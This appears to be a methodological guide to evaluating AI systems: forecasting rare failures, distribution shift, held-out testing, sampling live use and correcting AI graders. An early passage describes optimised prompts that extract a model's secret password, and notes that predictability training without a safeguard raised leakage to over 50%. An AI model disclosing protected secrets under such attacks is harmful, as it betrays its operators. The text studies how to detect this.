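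Forecast accuracy is hard to measure when probabilities are this small. If the true probability is one in 100,000, a forecast of one in a billion is too low by a factor of 10,000, but its absolute error is less than 0.00001. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities fixes that problem but gives an infinite error if the forecast is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule that measures relative error, stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

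#### When the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Real services may receive billions of queries, and attackers adapt to the model. The line also depends on only ten scores, so it can vary considerably between test sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum distinguished the causes of error in the forecast. Random variation in the top scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail curves away from the line, the forecast may be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast may be far too low.

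One demonstration of this used a model that had instructions to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast also failed on toxic messages that people had written, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For all 11 models tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

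By contrast, only a third of the forecasts in the earlier study were too low. A likely reason for the difference is that real messages include more rare kinds of query than prompts generated from a single template. Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each query. But they split the rewritten requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test and deployment sets, and the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set.

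An evaluator can look for this problem by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and checking it against another 10,000 from live use. Separate forecasts for different kinds of query also help, because a mixed sample may contain too few of the dangerous kind. Neither method can reveal a kind of query that has not yet appeared.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst cases fall closer to the forecast line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of about 14 and 60. But training for predictability alone can make the model riskier. In one version without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score, and the worst-case risk fell when they used it.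 The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the approach works on the much larger models behind major services.

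## Testing under conditions that differ from development

When users send a kind of request that the test lacked, forecasts of rare failures can be far too low and estimates of ordinary quality can be too high. An evaluator cannot test a system on next year's requests, but can keep data from some customers, sites or months out of development, test the system on those data, and use the fall in quality as a guide to how much later changes will reduce it. Held-out data contain changes that really happened, while reworded prompts and injected tool faults only imitate change.

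### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift can change how often each request occurs, how often each response is the correct one, or which response is correct for a given request.

Covariate shift changes the mix of requests, P(x), but not the correct response to any given request, P(y|x). For example, suppose a phone company adds voice input to an assistant that only accepted typed messages. The assistant now receives half-finished sentences and transcription errors, but the correct answer to a question about a late bill stays the same.

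Label shift changes how common each correct answer is, P(y), but not the distribution of cases with a given answer, P(x|y). Suppose a screening tool flags 90% of patients who have flu and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. In October, when 10% of patients have flu, a third of its alerts are right. In January, when 40% have it, three quarters are right, although the tool still flags the same percentage of each group.

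Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the correct response to the same request. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that approves a refund on day 20 is now wrong. The old answer key would still count that answer as right, so the evaluator has to correct the key before new test results can be valid.

### Holding out whole groups

Developers usually shuffle their data, train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. This random split gives a fair estimate only if later cases come from the same source as the shuffled data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early NIST competition in reading handwriting, in which census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with error rates below 1% on other samples of the census workers' writing did substantially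 worse on the students' writing.

Data from one source also tend to contain near-copies. A customer may send five emails about the same lost parcel, and a random split will probably put some of them in the development set and some in the test set. The same problem affects a team that buys a model and only writes the prompt. If the team adjusts the prompt on half of March's requests and tests it on the other half, both halves share March's customers, products and outages.

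To avoid this, the evaluator should decide what kind of thing will be new in use, such as a hospital or a phone model, and keep all the data from each one on the same side of the split. A company that plans to sell to new hospitals should hold out entire hospitals, and one that expects its customers to change phones should hold out entire phone models. To test on later dates, developers can build the system with data from before a cut-off and test it on later data, leaving a gap between the two as long as the usual delay before release. They also need a separate held-out group for tuning, because a test group is no longer new once they have tuned the system on it.

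Many records from one group, like repeated runs of the same prompts, are not independent evidence. Ten thousand records from one held-out hospital are a single observation of how well the system works at new hospitals. With data from five hospitals, an evaluator can hold out each in turn and report all five scores.

### The size of the drop

Two collections of datasets turned such tests into standard benchmarks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets that test models on groups that are new or underrepresented in training, such as unfamiliar hospitals, wildlife cameras, shoppers or code repositories. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) added six tasks in which a model is trained on earlier data and tested on later data.

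| Task | New in the test | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | Koh and colleagues |
| Completing Python code | Repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% | Koh and colleagues |
| Predicting return to hospital within 15 days | Later years | 73.0% | 61.3% | Yao and colleagues |
| Sorting news headlines by topic | Later years | 79.4% | 70.4% | Yao and colleagues |
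| Classifying land use in satellite images | Later years | 58.1% | 54.1% | Yao and colleagues |

Yao and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital from records of diagnoses and treatments. For patients from 2008 to 2013, the model had a 91% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. For later patients, that chance fell to 73%, although the later figure varied by about nine points between training runs.

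Wild-Time reports a model's accuracy in its worst period as well as its average. A model that classified the sex of students in American yearbook photos was right 79.5% of the time on average after 1970, but only 63.1% in its worst period. An alternative protocol, a data stream, trains a model on data up to each date in turn and tests it on the next few periods, which is closer to what happens when an owner updates a service regularly.

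Both teams chose tasks with clear drops, so the table shows how much quality can fall but not how often it does. Koh and colleagues list several real shifts that they left out because performance barely changed, including recognizing objects for self-driving cars in new places and classifying product reviews over time.

A drop can also occur because the new cases are harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than others, and densely packed plants are harder to tell apart. To separate this effect from unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the new region and tested both models on the same images from that region. The second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so the difficulty of the images did not fully explain the drop. This comparison can help an owner decide whether more training data would help, but the 49.6% is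 enough for estimating how well the system will work.

### Predicting quality for a new mix of use

If only the mix of requests is going to change, the evaluator may not need a new test. Importance weighting re-uses the old results but counts each one according to how common that kind of request will be. For n test requests x₁ to xₙ with quality scores s₁ to sₙ, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × sᵢ, with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_test(x).

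The weight is the same kind of ratio as in importance sampling for rare harmful answers, but applied to requests instead of outputs. Nobody knows the probability of an individual free-text request, so evaluators sort requests into groups and give each request a weight equal to its group's share of the new operational profile divided by the group's share of the test.

Suppose the phone company tested its assistant on 900 typed requests and 100 spoken ones, and expects 40% of requests to be spoken next year.

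| | Typed | Spoken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 90% | 10% | |
| Score | 94% | 70% | 91.6% |
| Share next year | 60% | 40% | |
| Weight | 0.67 | 4 | |
| Contribution to next year's score | 56.4 points | 28 points | 84.4% |

The prediction is less precise than the original score, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.8, because it depends heavily on the 100 spoken requests. An evaluator who expects the mix of requests to change should therefore give the growing group a larger share of the test than it has in current use.

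Weighting cannot make up for a group that is absent from the test. If a tenth of next year's requests will be photographs of bills, their weight is 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. Leaving them out of the calculation assumes that the assistant will score the same on photographs as on the other requests. If the other 90% of requests keep the mix in the table, the test shows only that the overall score will be between 76%, if the assistant fails on every photograph, and 86%, if it fails on none. Importance weighting can deal only with a change in the proportions of known groups, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. They call the arrival of unseen groups domain generalization.

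Weighting also fails if quality within a group changes. For example, the spoken requests in the test may have come from quiet offices, while next year's will come from the street, where the assistant resolves only half of them. Overall quality will then be 76.4%, but the formula will still give 84.4%, and evaluators cannot detect the error from the old data. They could detect it by grading 100 recent spoken requests, because a fall from 70% to 50% is about four standard errors. Concept shift causes the same failure, because the old scores are based on answers that are no longer correct.

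For label shift, the evaluator can weight each case by how common its correct answer will be relative to how common it is in the test data. In the flu example, moving from October to January would give each patient with flu a weight of 4 and each other patient a weight of two thirds.

### Finding a position in two mines

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to the same models in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. They wanted to locate people in mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, and a smartphone can record the pattern as its owner walks. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise a section of tunnel and the direction of walking from a few seconds of readings. They worked in two German mines, an old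 silver mine with 95 possible answers and a former uranium mine with 40, and carried out 7,003 training runs.

Their quality score was macro-averaged precision. Precision for a location is the share of predictions naming it that are correct, and the average weights all locations equally. Random guessing among K locations scores 1/K. The tests became harder in four stages.

1. Random split: the training and test data come from the same recordings.
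2. New device: the test uses a phone that supplied no training data.
3. New person: the test uses recordings by someone absent from the training data, on a phone that is also absent.
4. Later date: the unchanged models face recordings made 34 months later, on a phone released after training.

In the silver mine, the researchers tested 112 configurations (here, combinations of input data and training settings) in each of the first three stages. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 with a new device and 0.532 with a new person. When the researchers compared each configuration's own results across stages, the random split overstated quality by a median of 0.14 for a new device and 0.41 for a new person. Precision followed the same pattern in the uranium mine, where the best model's fell from 0.999 to 0.83 and then 0.61.

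Near-copies explain part of the gap. The software cut each walk into overlapping windows, and two windows of 700 readings that start one reading apart share 699 of them. A random split therefore put almost identical windows into both the training and test data. When windows started 100 readings apart instead of 2, the random-split score fell by a median of 0.26, though some of that drop came from having less training data. Platte and colleagues recommend reporting a random-split score only as an upper bound, together with the overlap.

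#### After 34 months

By the last stage, the team could reach only 42 of the silver mine's 95 locations. One configuration, which the researchers had trained 299 times, had a median precision of 0.41 on those 42. Its 5% quantile was 0.39, 16.5 times the chance level of 1/42. Almost every training run therefore produced a model far better than guessing, although more than half of its predictions at a typical location were still wrong.

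The models with the best type of input had a median precision of 0.656 when tested on a new person in the original campaign. After 34 months, their median precision, scored in the same way, was only 0.187, a loss of 47 percentage points. The researchers divided this loss by cause as follows.

| Part of the loss | Points |
|---|---|
| 53 inaccessible locations, each counted as zero | 23.5 |
| Gain from also accepting a neighbouring section | 21.4 |
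| Remainder | 2.1 |

The 23.5 points are an artefact of the scoring, because no model could get credit for places that nobody visited. The 21.4 points are harder to interpret. Someone had removed the location markers after the first campaign, and the team reconstructed their positions from plans and landmarks, so the boundaries between sections moved. Accepting a neighbouring section as correct allows for that, but it also rewards guessing, which could account for about half of the gain. Platte and colleagues therefore defend only an upper limit of about 23 points for real change in the magnetic patterns, and even that may include an effect of the new phone.

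Because the score leaves out inaccessible locations, a prediction that sends someone to a closed tunnel doesn't count against the model. The researchers therefore also reported the share of predictions that named a closed location. One type of input had a precision of 0.36, slightly better than two others at 0.34, but 41% of its predictions named closed locations, compared with about 10% and 12% for the others. An evaluator of a shopping assistant would need a similar check for discontinued products.

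#### A misleading mean

One configuration shows why the researchers repeated the same training so many times. In 34 of its 77 runs, training collapsed and the model named the same location every time, with a precision of 0.0003. In the other 43 runs, precision ranged from 0.07 to 0.75. The mean was 0.325, about 31 times the chance level, and easily passed a standard statistical test against chance. But the 5% quantile was only a thirtieth of the chance level, and a single training run had a 44% chance of producing a useless model.

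The 5% quantile can miss a problem too. In another configuration, 8 of 282 runs scored about 0.70 while the rest scored around 0.94. Those eight were 2.8% of the runs, so the 5% quantile was still 0.93. A plot of all the runs would show the low scores clearly.

#### How far the results extend

The numbers come from only two people in each mine, and the retest after 34 months consisted of two walks by one person. In the uranium mine, each person always carried the same phones, so a test on a new device could also be a test on a new person. For one configuration there, the original run scored 0.825 but 78 repeats had a median of 0.648, and it is impossible to tell from the surviving logs whether chance or a difference in the set-up caused the gap.

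Repeated training also measures only the variation caused by randomness in training. For the configuration with a 5% quantile of 0.39, the researchers recalculated precision with random selections of the 42 locations. The 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.48, several times wider than the spread between training runs. With only two people, they could not estimate how much precision varies from person to person.

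The gaps of 0.14 and 0.41 are therefore a poor guide to other systems, particularly those whose data overlap less. The procedure is easier to apply elsewhere, and it need not take much computing time. The researchers estimate that 59 repeated trainings of one configuration, the minimum for a lower confidence limit on the 5% quantile, would take 22 hours on a graphics processor. A customer of an AI company can't retrain the company's model, but can still hold out people, sites and dates for testing.

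### Language models and later material

Developers train language models on text up to a cut-off date, and people then use the models on newer material. Thomas and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by the date of the underlying text and calculated a score for each year. Quality didn't always fall as the material got newer. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting scientific citations for newer papers, but did better on newer articles in a test about the news. The news articles all date from 2020 or earlier, long before the models' release, so the news results reflect differences between years rather than the models becoming outdated after release.

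In both tests, the most recent year was the best single predictor of the next. The researchers then ran 19 open models on 12 dated datasets and compared two forecasts of the next score. One was the average of all past scores, which is what an undated benchmark reports, and the other was the latest score. Using the latest score reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, the reduction was 45%.

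For example, a model that scores 90%, 87%, 84% and 81% in four successive years has an average score of 85.5%. If it keeps declining at the same rate, it will score 78% next year, so the average would be a prediction 7.5 points too high, and the latest score would be 3 points too high. Methods that extrapolate the trend can do better still, and for monthly forecasts, every one the researchers tried was more accurate than using the latest score.

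Better forecasts don't always lead to a better choice of model. With yearly data, methods that accounted for time roughly halved the number of cases in which the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one. With monthly data, relying on the latest score didn't improve the choice, because much of the monthly change affected all the models alike.

The effect can be drastic on tasks that depend directly on recent knowledge. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of academic references. Four models that had worked well on older papers flagged many more genuine references as suspect when the references came from papers published in 2024 and 2025, and their false-alarm rates rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. A later training cut-off didn't guarantee better results, since a model may have seen a paper in training without being able to recall it reliably. *Asking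 For An Old Friend* (2026), which covers questions about legislation, cites earlier work in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release.

Users' requests change as well. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines real English-language requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Later requests tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on older requests and compared their answers with those of models also trained on requests from the test period. The models trained only on older requests did modestly worse. An AI grader preferred their answers in 37% of comparisons and the up-to-date models' answers in 44%, with ties in most of the rest.

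The same study found a far larger effect between user groups and between locations than between periods. Models trained on one group of users lost 87% of comparisons against models trained on the group that sent the test requests, and won 2%. Models trained on one location lost 88% against models trained on the test location, and won 1%. Yet by the study's main measure of similarity, requests differed slightly less between user groups than between periods. Either that measure doesn't capture the differences that affected the results, or something other than the requests distinguished the models. The results come from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with narrow extra training, and larger general-purpose models may be less sensitive to such changes.

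The websites and tools that agents use also get redesigned. *TimeWarp* (2026) tested open-source web agents on different versions of websites and found that the agents can be brittle when a site changes, even if the task stays the same.

A model may score lower on newer questions because the older ones were in its training data, which made its earlier scores too high, rather than because it copes badly with new material. The wording and format of the questions can also affect whether a decline appears. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline after the training cut-off when eight leading models answered questions that a language model had written about scientific papers, but it did find one with fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A decline that others had reported on LiveCodeBench disappeared when a language model rephrased the problems without changing their solutions.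 An evaluator who sees a drop should therefore try rephrased questions, and also test a model with a later cut-off on questions from both periods. If that model does equally well on both, the newer questions are probably not harder.

### Whether familiar accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Tests on held-out groups take time and data, but there is strong evidence that the model with the best ordinary score is often also the best elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between 162 models, even though the new images came from later years. Accuracy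 usually fell on new data, but by a predictable amount, and models that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on new data too.

An evaluator can sometimes use this pattern without marking any new answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracy on new data, plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, follows a straight line, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer follows almost the same line. The evaluator can therefore run several models on both sets of data, fit a line to their rates of agreement, and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the familiar data. If the rates of agreement are widely scattered around the line, accuracy is probably unpredictable too, and the evaluator should mark some of the new data instead.

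The tumour images in the table are a serious exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Accuracy at familiar hospitals barely predicted which models would do well at the new one.

In the silver mine, 83 configurations scored above 0.95 on the random split. The higher-scoring ones tended to do worse with a new device or a new person (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65, where −1 would be a complete reversal), so choosing among them by random-split score would have been worse than choosing at random. The rankings for a new device and a new person were similar, partly because the new-person test also used a new device.

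These exceptions probably occur because a model can learn a cue that works only in familiar conditions. Platte and colleagues added the phone's orientation to its magnetic readings. For one type of input in the uranium mine, this raised the median score by 0.01 on the random split but lowered it by 0.20 with a new device and 0.17 with a new person. People hold their phones differently, so the orientation probably helped the models to recognise a particular recording rather than a place. Relying more on such a cue raises a model's score in an ordinary test, but it also makes the score fall further when the cue stops working.

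Experiments with planted cues support this explanation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of digits in which colour was a misleading clue. When the training labels had few errors, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data, but with many errors the relationship reversed. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that misleading cues can make the relationship crescent-shaped instead of linear, with agreement between models higher than their accuracy, so a prediction based on agreement would be too optimistic.

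*Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that many of the examples of a straight line come from image recognition, so the owner of a language-model service shouldn't assume the same pattern will hold. A small test under the new conditions is a useful safeguard. With 200 marked cases per model, a drop from 95% to 50% would be obvious, but two models scoring around 80% would have to differ by about eight points before the evaluator could be confident which was better.

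## Sampling and grading live use

After release, the system's logs show the real operational profile, so its owner no longer has to guess what people will ask. But the logs rarely show whether each answer was right. To estimate the quality distribution from live use, an evaluator therefore has to sample requests, grade the answers and allow for grading errors.

### Choosing which requests to grade

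A simple random sample gives every request the same chance of selection, so its average score estimates the average for all live use. But the sample contains few requests of any rare type. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a month and 1,000 of them are for refunds, where mistakes are expensive. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten refund requests.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing requests into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate sample from each. The strata usually reflect the type of task and the harm that a mistake could do. Here the evaluator might grade 400 refund requests and 600 others. If 20% of the refund answers and 5% of the others are wrong, the sample contains 110 errors, or 11%. That is far too high for the service as a whole, because refunds make up 40% of the sample but only 1% of use. Weighting each stratum by its share of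 use gives

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.15%.

The standard error for refunds is now 2 percentage points, compared with about 13 for a sample of ten, while the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.7 to 0.9 points. For a quantile or any other summary, each graded refund request counts as 2.5 requests and every other graded request counts as 165.

Results for separate strata can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in the average. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect the fall, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when an expensive AI grader checked 30% of the answers.

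An owner can use an automatic filter to find dangerous cases, provided that people also check some of the requests it doesn't flag. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, and people read all of those and find 50 harmful answers. They also read a random 500 of the other 99,000 and find one. One in 500 implies about 198 among the 99,000, so the estimated total is 248, compared with the 50 the owner would have reported from the flagged requests alone. The estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for harmful answers among the unflagged requests runs from about 5 to 1,100.

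Privacy restricts which conversations people may read. A business customer's contract may forbid the owner to store them, and users may have refused to let staff see theirs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for using personal data and limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because a description of a rare illness may identify the person who wrote it.

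Users who opt out form a stratum with no sample. If they send 30% of requests and the assistant resolves 95% of the rest, overall quality could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Where the terms allow automatic processing, software can grade these conversations on the customer's own servers and export only the totals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that outside researchers can usually only send a system their own inputs, so they can't sample real use.

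### Late, missing and self-selected outcomes

Sometimes the outcome eventually shows whether an answer was right. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of repair bookings wrong, and customers report 60% of the errors within a week and the rest within a month. Week-old bookings will show an error rate of 6%, so recent quality will look better than older quality even though it hasn't changed. The evaluator should compare bookings at the same age or divide the 6% by 0.6. Both methods work as long as customers report errors as quickly as before.

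Some errors never show up in the records, such as when an assistant wrongly rejects an insurance claim and the customer gives up. Someone has to check a random sample of rejected claims to find such cases. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) regard the lack of known correct answers as inherent to live use.

User ratings are plentiful, but they come from the few people who choose to give them. Suppose 90% of 10,000 answers are good, and that 1% of users with a good answer and 10% of users with a bad one leave a rating. The owner receives 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, so only 47% are positive. If dissatisfied users get tired of complaining and rate half as often, the figure rises to 64% although quality hasn't changed. Collecting more ratings in the same way doesn't remove this bias. It is better for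 the owner to invite a random sample of users to rate their answers, and then to grade some of the answers given to those who don't reply.

### Estimating quality from confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation uses a system's confidence in its answers to estimate its success rate, without needing outcomes from the period it covers. If the system is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected success rate. For example, if it gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%, about 570 + 280 = 850 of the 1,000 should be right. If harder requests become more common and it instead gives 400 answers with 95% confidence and 600 with 70%, the estimate correctly falls from 85% to 80%.

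The method fails when calibration changes. After concept shift, for example, an assistant may remain just as confident in answers that are no longer correct, so the estimate won't fall. Language models are also often poorly calibrated to begin with, as the tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed. An evaluator can replace each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, but keeping those rates up to date requires grading recent answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

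Disagreement between models is another signal that doesn't require true answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use it in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* to distinguish shifts that reduce performance from harmless ones. They tested the method on standard benchmarks and hospital data. They present it as a way to raise an alert, so an owner would still need grades to find out how good the answers are.

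### Correcting a grader's mistakes

Human grading is slow, so many owners have an AI model grade the answers. How well this works depends on the task. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, although people's preferences are inconsistent. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 87% of similar pairs and 97% of dissimilar ones.

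A grader can rank answers well and still be too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes two models whose essay scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated grades from one model made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

For pass-or-fail grades, two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the true share of good answers is p, the share that the grader passes is

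q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader passes 92% of answers, and earlier human checks show that it passes 95% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then p = (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.72/0.75 = 96%. Out of 1,000 answers, 960 are good and 40 are bad. The grader passes 912 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, for a total of 920. Its verdicts match human judgments on 94.4% of answers, but it fails 8% of them when only 4% are bad.

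Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that the raw pass rate is too low for good systems and too high for bad ones. With the grader in the example, the raw rate equals the true rate only at 80%. The raw rate also understates changes, because with this grader a 10-point fall in the true rate lowers it by only 7.5 points.

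AI grades need the correction even when they agree closely with people's grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that statistical tests on raw AI grades too often detect differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

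The evaluator knows sensitivity and specificity only from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the AI have graded. With n machine-graded answers, and m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the calibration set, the standard error of p is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1),

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Suppose the AI grades 10,000 answers and people grade a random 200, of which 192 are good and 8 are bad. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 92% to 100%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exactly known would give an interval of 95.3% to 96.7%, which is much too narrow. Most of the uncertainty comes from sensitivity, because most of the answers are good.

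Even a perfect result in the calibration set doesn't remove this uncertainty. A grader that passes all 30 known good answers has an estimated sensitivity of 100%, but by the rule of three the true figure could be as low as 90%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore uses a range of plausible values in such cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* repeated the correction 10,000 times, resampling the papers and redrawing both error rates each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

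#### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it becomes unstable when that number is close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At 0.09, an error of one point in the pass rate would become an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. Fiedler also found that correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one of them can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better. An owner should therefore measure the grader's error rates again after a major update to the system, even if the grader is the same.

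A grader's results cannot be corrected if it never reports a failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand, using scripted conversations rather than real customers' conversations. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects. In an earlier, overlapping batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

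The AI grader had flagged many of these defects. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But its marking scheme covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use these marks and covered only crashes and a few fixed conditions. An evaluator can find such gaps by having people read whole conversations, including ones that the grader passed. Many of the missed defects, such as confirming an outdated order, were visible only across several messages.

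### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many inexpensive machine grades with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for any kind of machine prediction. To estimate average quality, an evaluator takes four steps.

1. Have the AI grade a large sample of N answers and calculate the average.
2. Have people grade a separate random sample of n answers from the same period, and have the AI grade those too.
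3. Subtract the AI's grade from the human grade for each answer in the small sample, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the result of step 1.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)],

where f is the AI's grade, y is the human grade, and x̃ⱼ and xᵢ are answers from the large and small samples. If the AI passes 92% of the large sample, and people pass 4 points more of the small sample than the AI does, the estimate is 96%. Its standard error is √(σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n), where σ_f² is the variance of the AI's grades and σ_d² is the variance of the differences.

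The differences can vary so much that the machine grades make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies every machine grade by a factor λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human grades, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the grader in the example, with 10,000 machine grades and 200 human ones, the methods compare as follows.

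| Method | Expected result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades alone | 92% | 0.3 points |
| Human grades alone | 96% | 1.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 96% | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 96% | 1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.38 | 96% | 1.2 points |

Two of the corrected estimates are less precise than the average of the 200 human grades. The grader disagrees with people on 5.6% of answers, while only 4% of answers are bad, so its mistakes add more variation than its grades remove. This can easily happen with real graders. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on one set of chatbot comparisons and found that none was accurate enough for the sensitivity and specificity correction to beat human grades alone. One was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

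*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the tuned method reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and machine grades. In the example the squared correlation is 0.29, so about 142 human grades can replace 200. Arawjo considers a grader worthwhile from about 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2, and sets a minimum of 15 human grades.

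*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares pairs of machine translation systems using automatic scores. When the scores came from one language model alone, 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the same scores with human grades, contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human grades alone.

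An expensive AI grader can replace people in this method. In Li's test, a grader that cost an eighth as much marked every answer, and the expensive one marked a sample. Together they could detect a fall in quality in one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the expensive grader for every answer, although even at 43% they missed the fall in 28% of runs.

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human grades. If the evaluator reuses an old calibration set in which only 80% of answers were good, the grader's two kinds of error cancel out in that set, so the average difference is zero and the original method gives 92% instead of 96%. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 96%, provided that the grader treats good and bad answers as it did before. The correction is therefore better for a large calibration set that the owner wants to reuse for months. With either method, the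 evaluator shouldn't use the same human grades both to improve the grader's instructions and to correct its results, because the grader will look more accurate on those answers than on others.

### Why a corrected mean does not correct the tail

Suppose human graders give 98 of 100 answers a score of 5 and the other two a 1, while an AI grader gives 96 a 5 and four a 3. Both averages are 4.92, so the AI grader's mean needs no correction. But the worst 2% of answers average 1 under human grading and 3 under AI grading, because the AI grader scored both of the bad answers too high.

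Correcting a pass rate doesn't show which grades are wrong either. In the earlier example, the grader rejects 80 of 1,000 answers, and 48 of those are good. A user who receives ten good answers has a 9% chance of having at least two of them rejected, so a list of the worst-served users would include many who had no problem.

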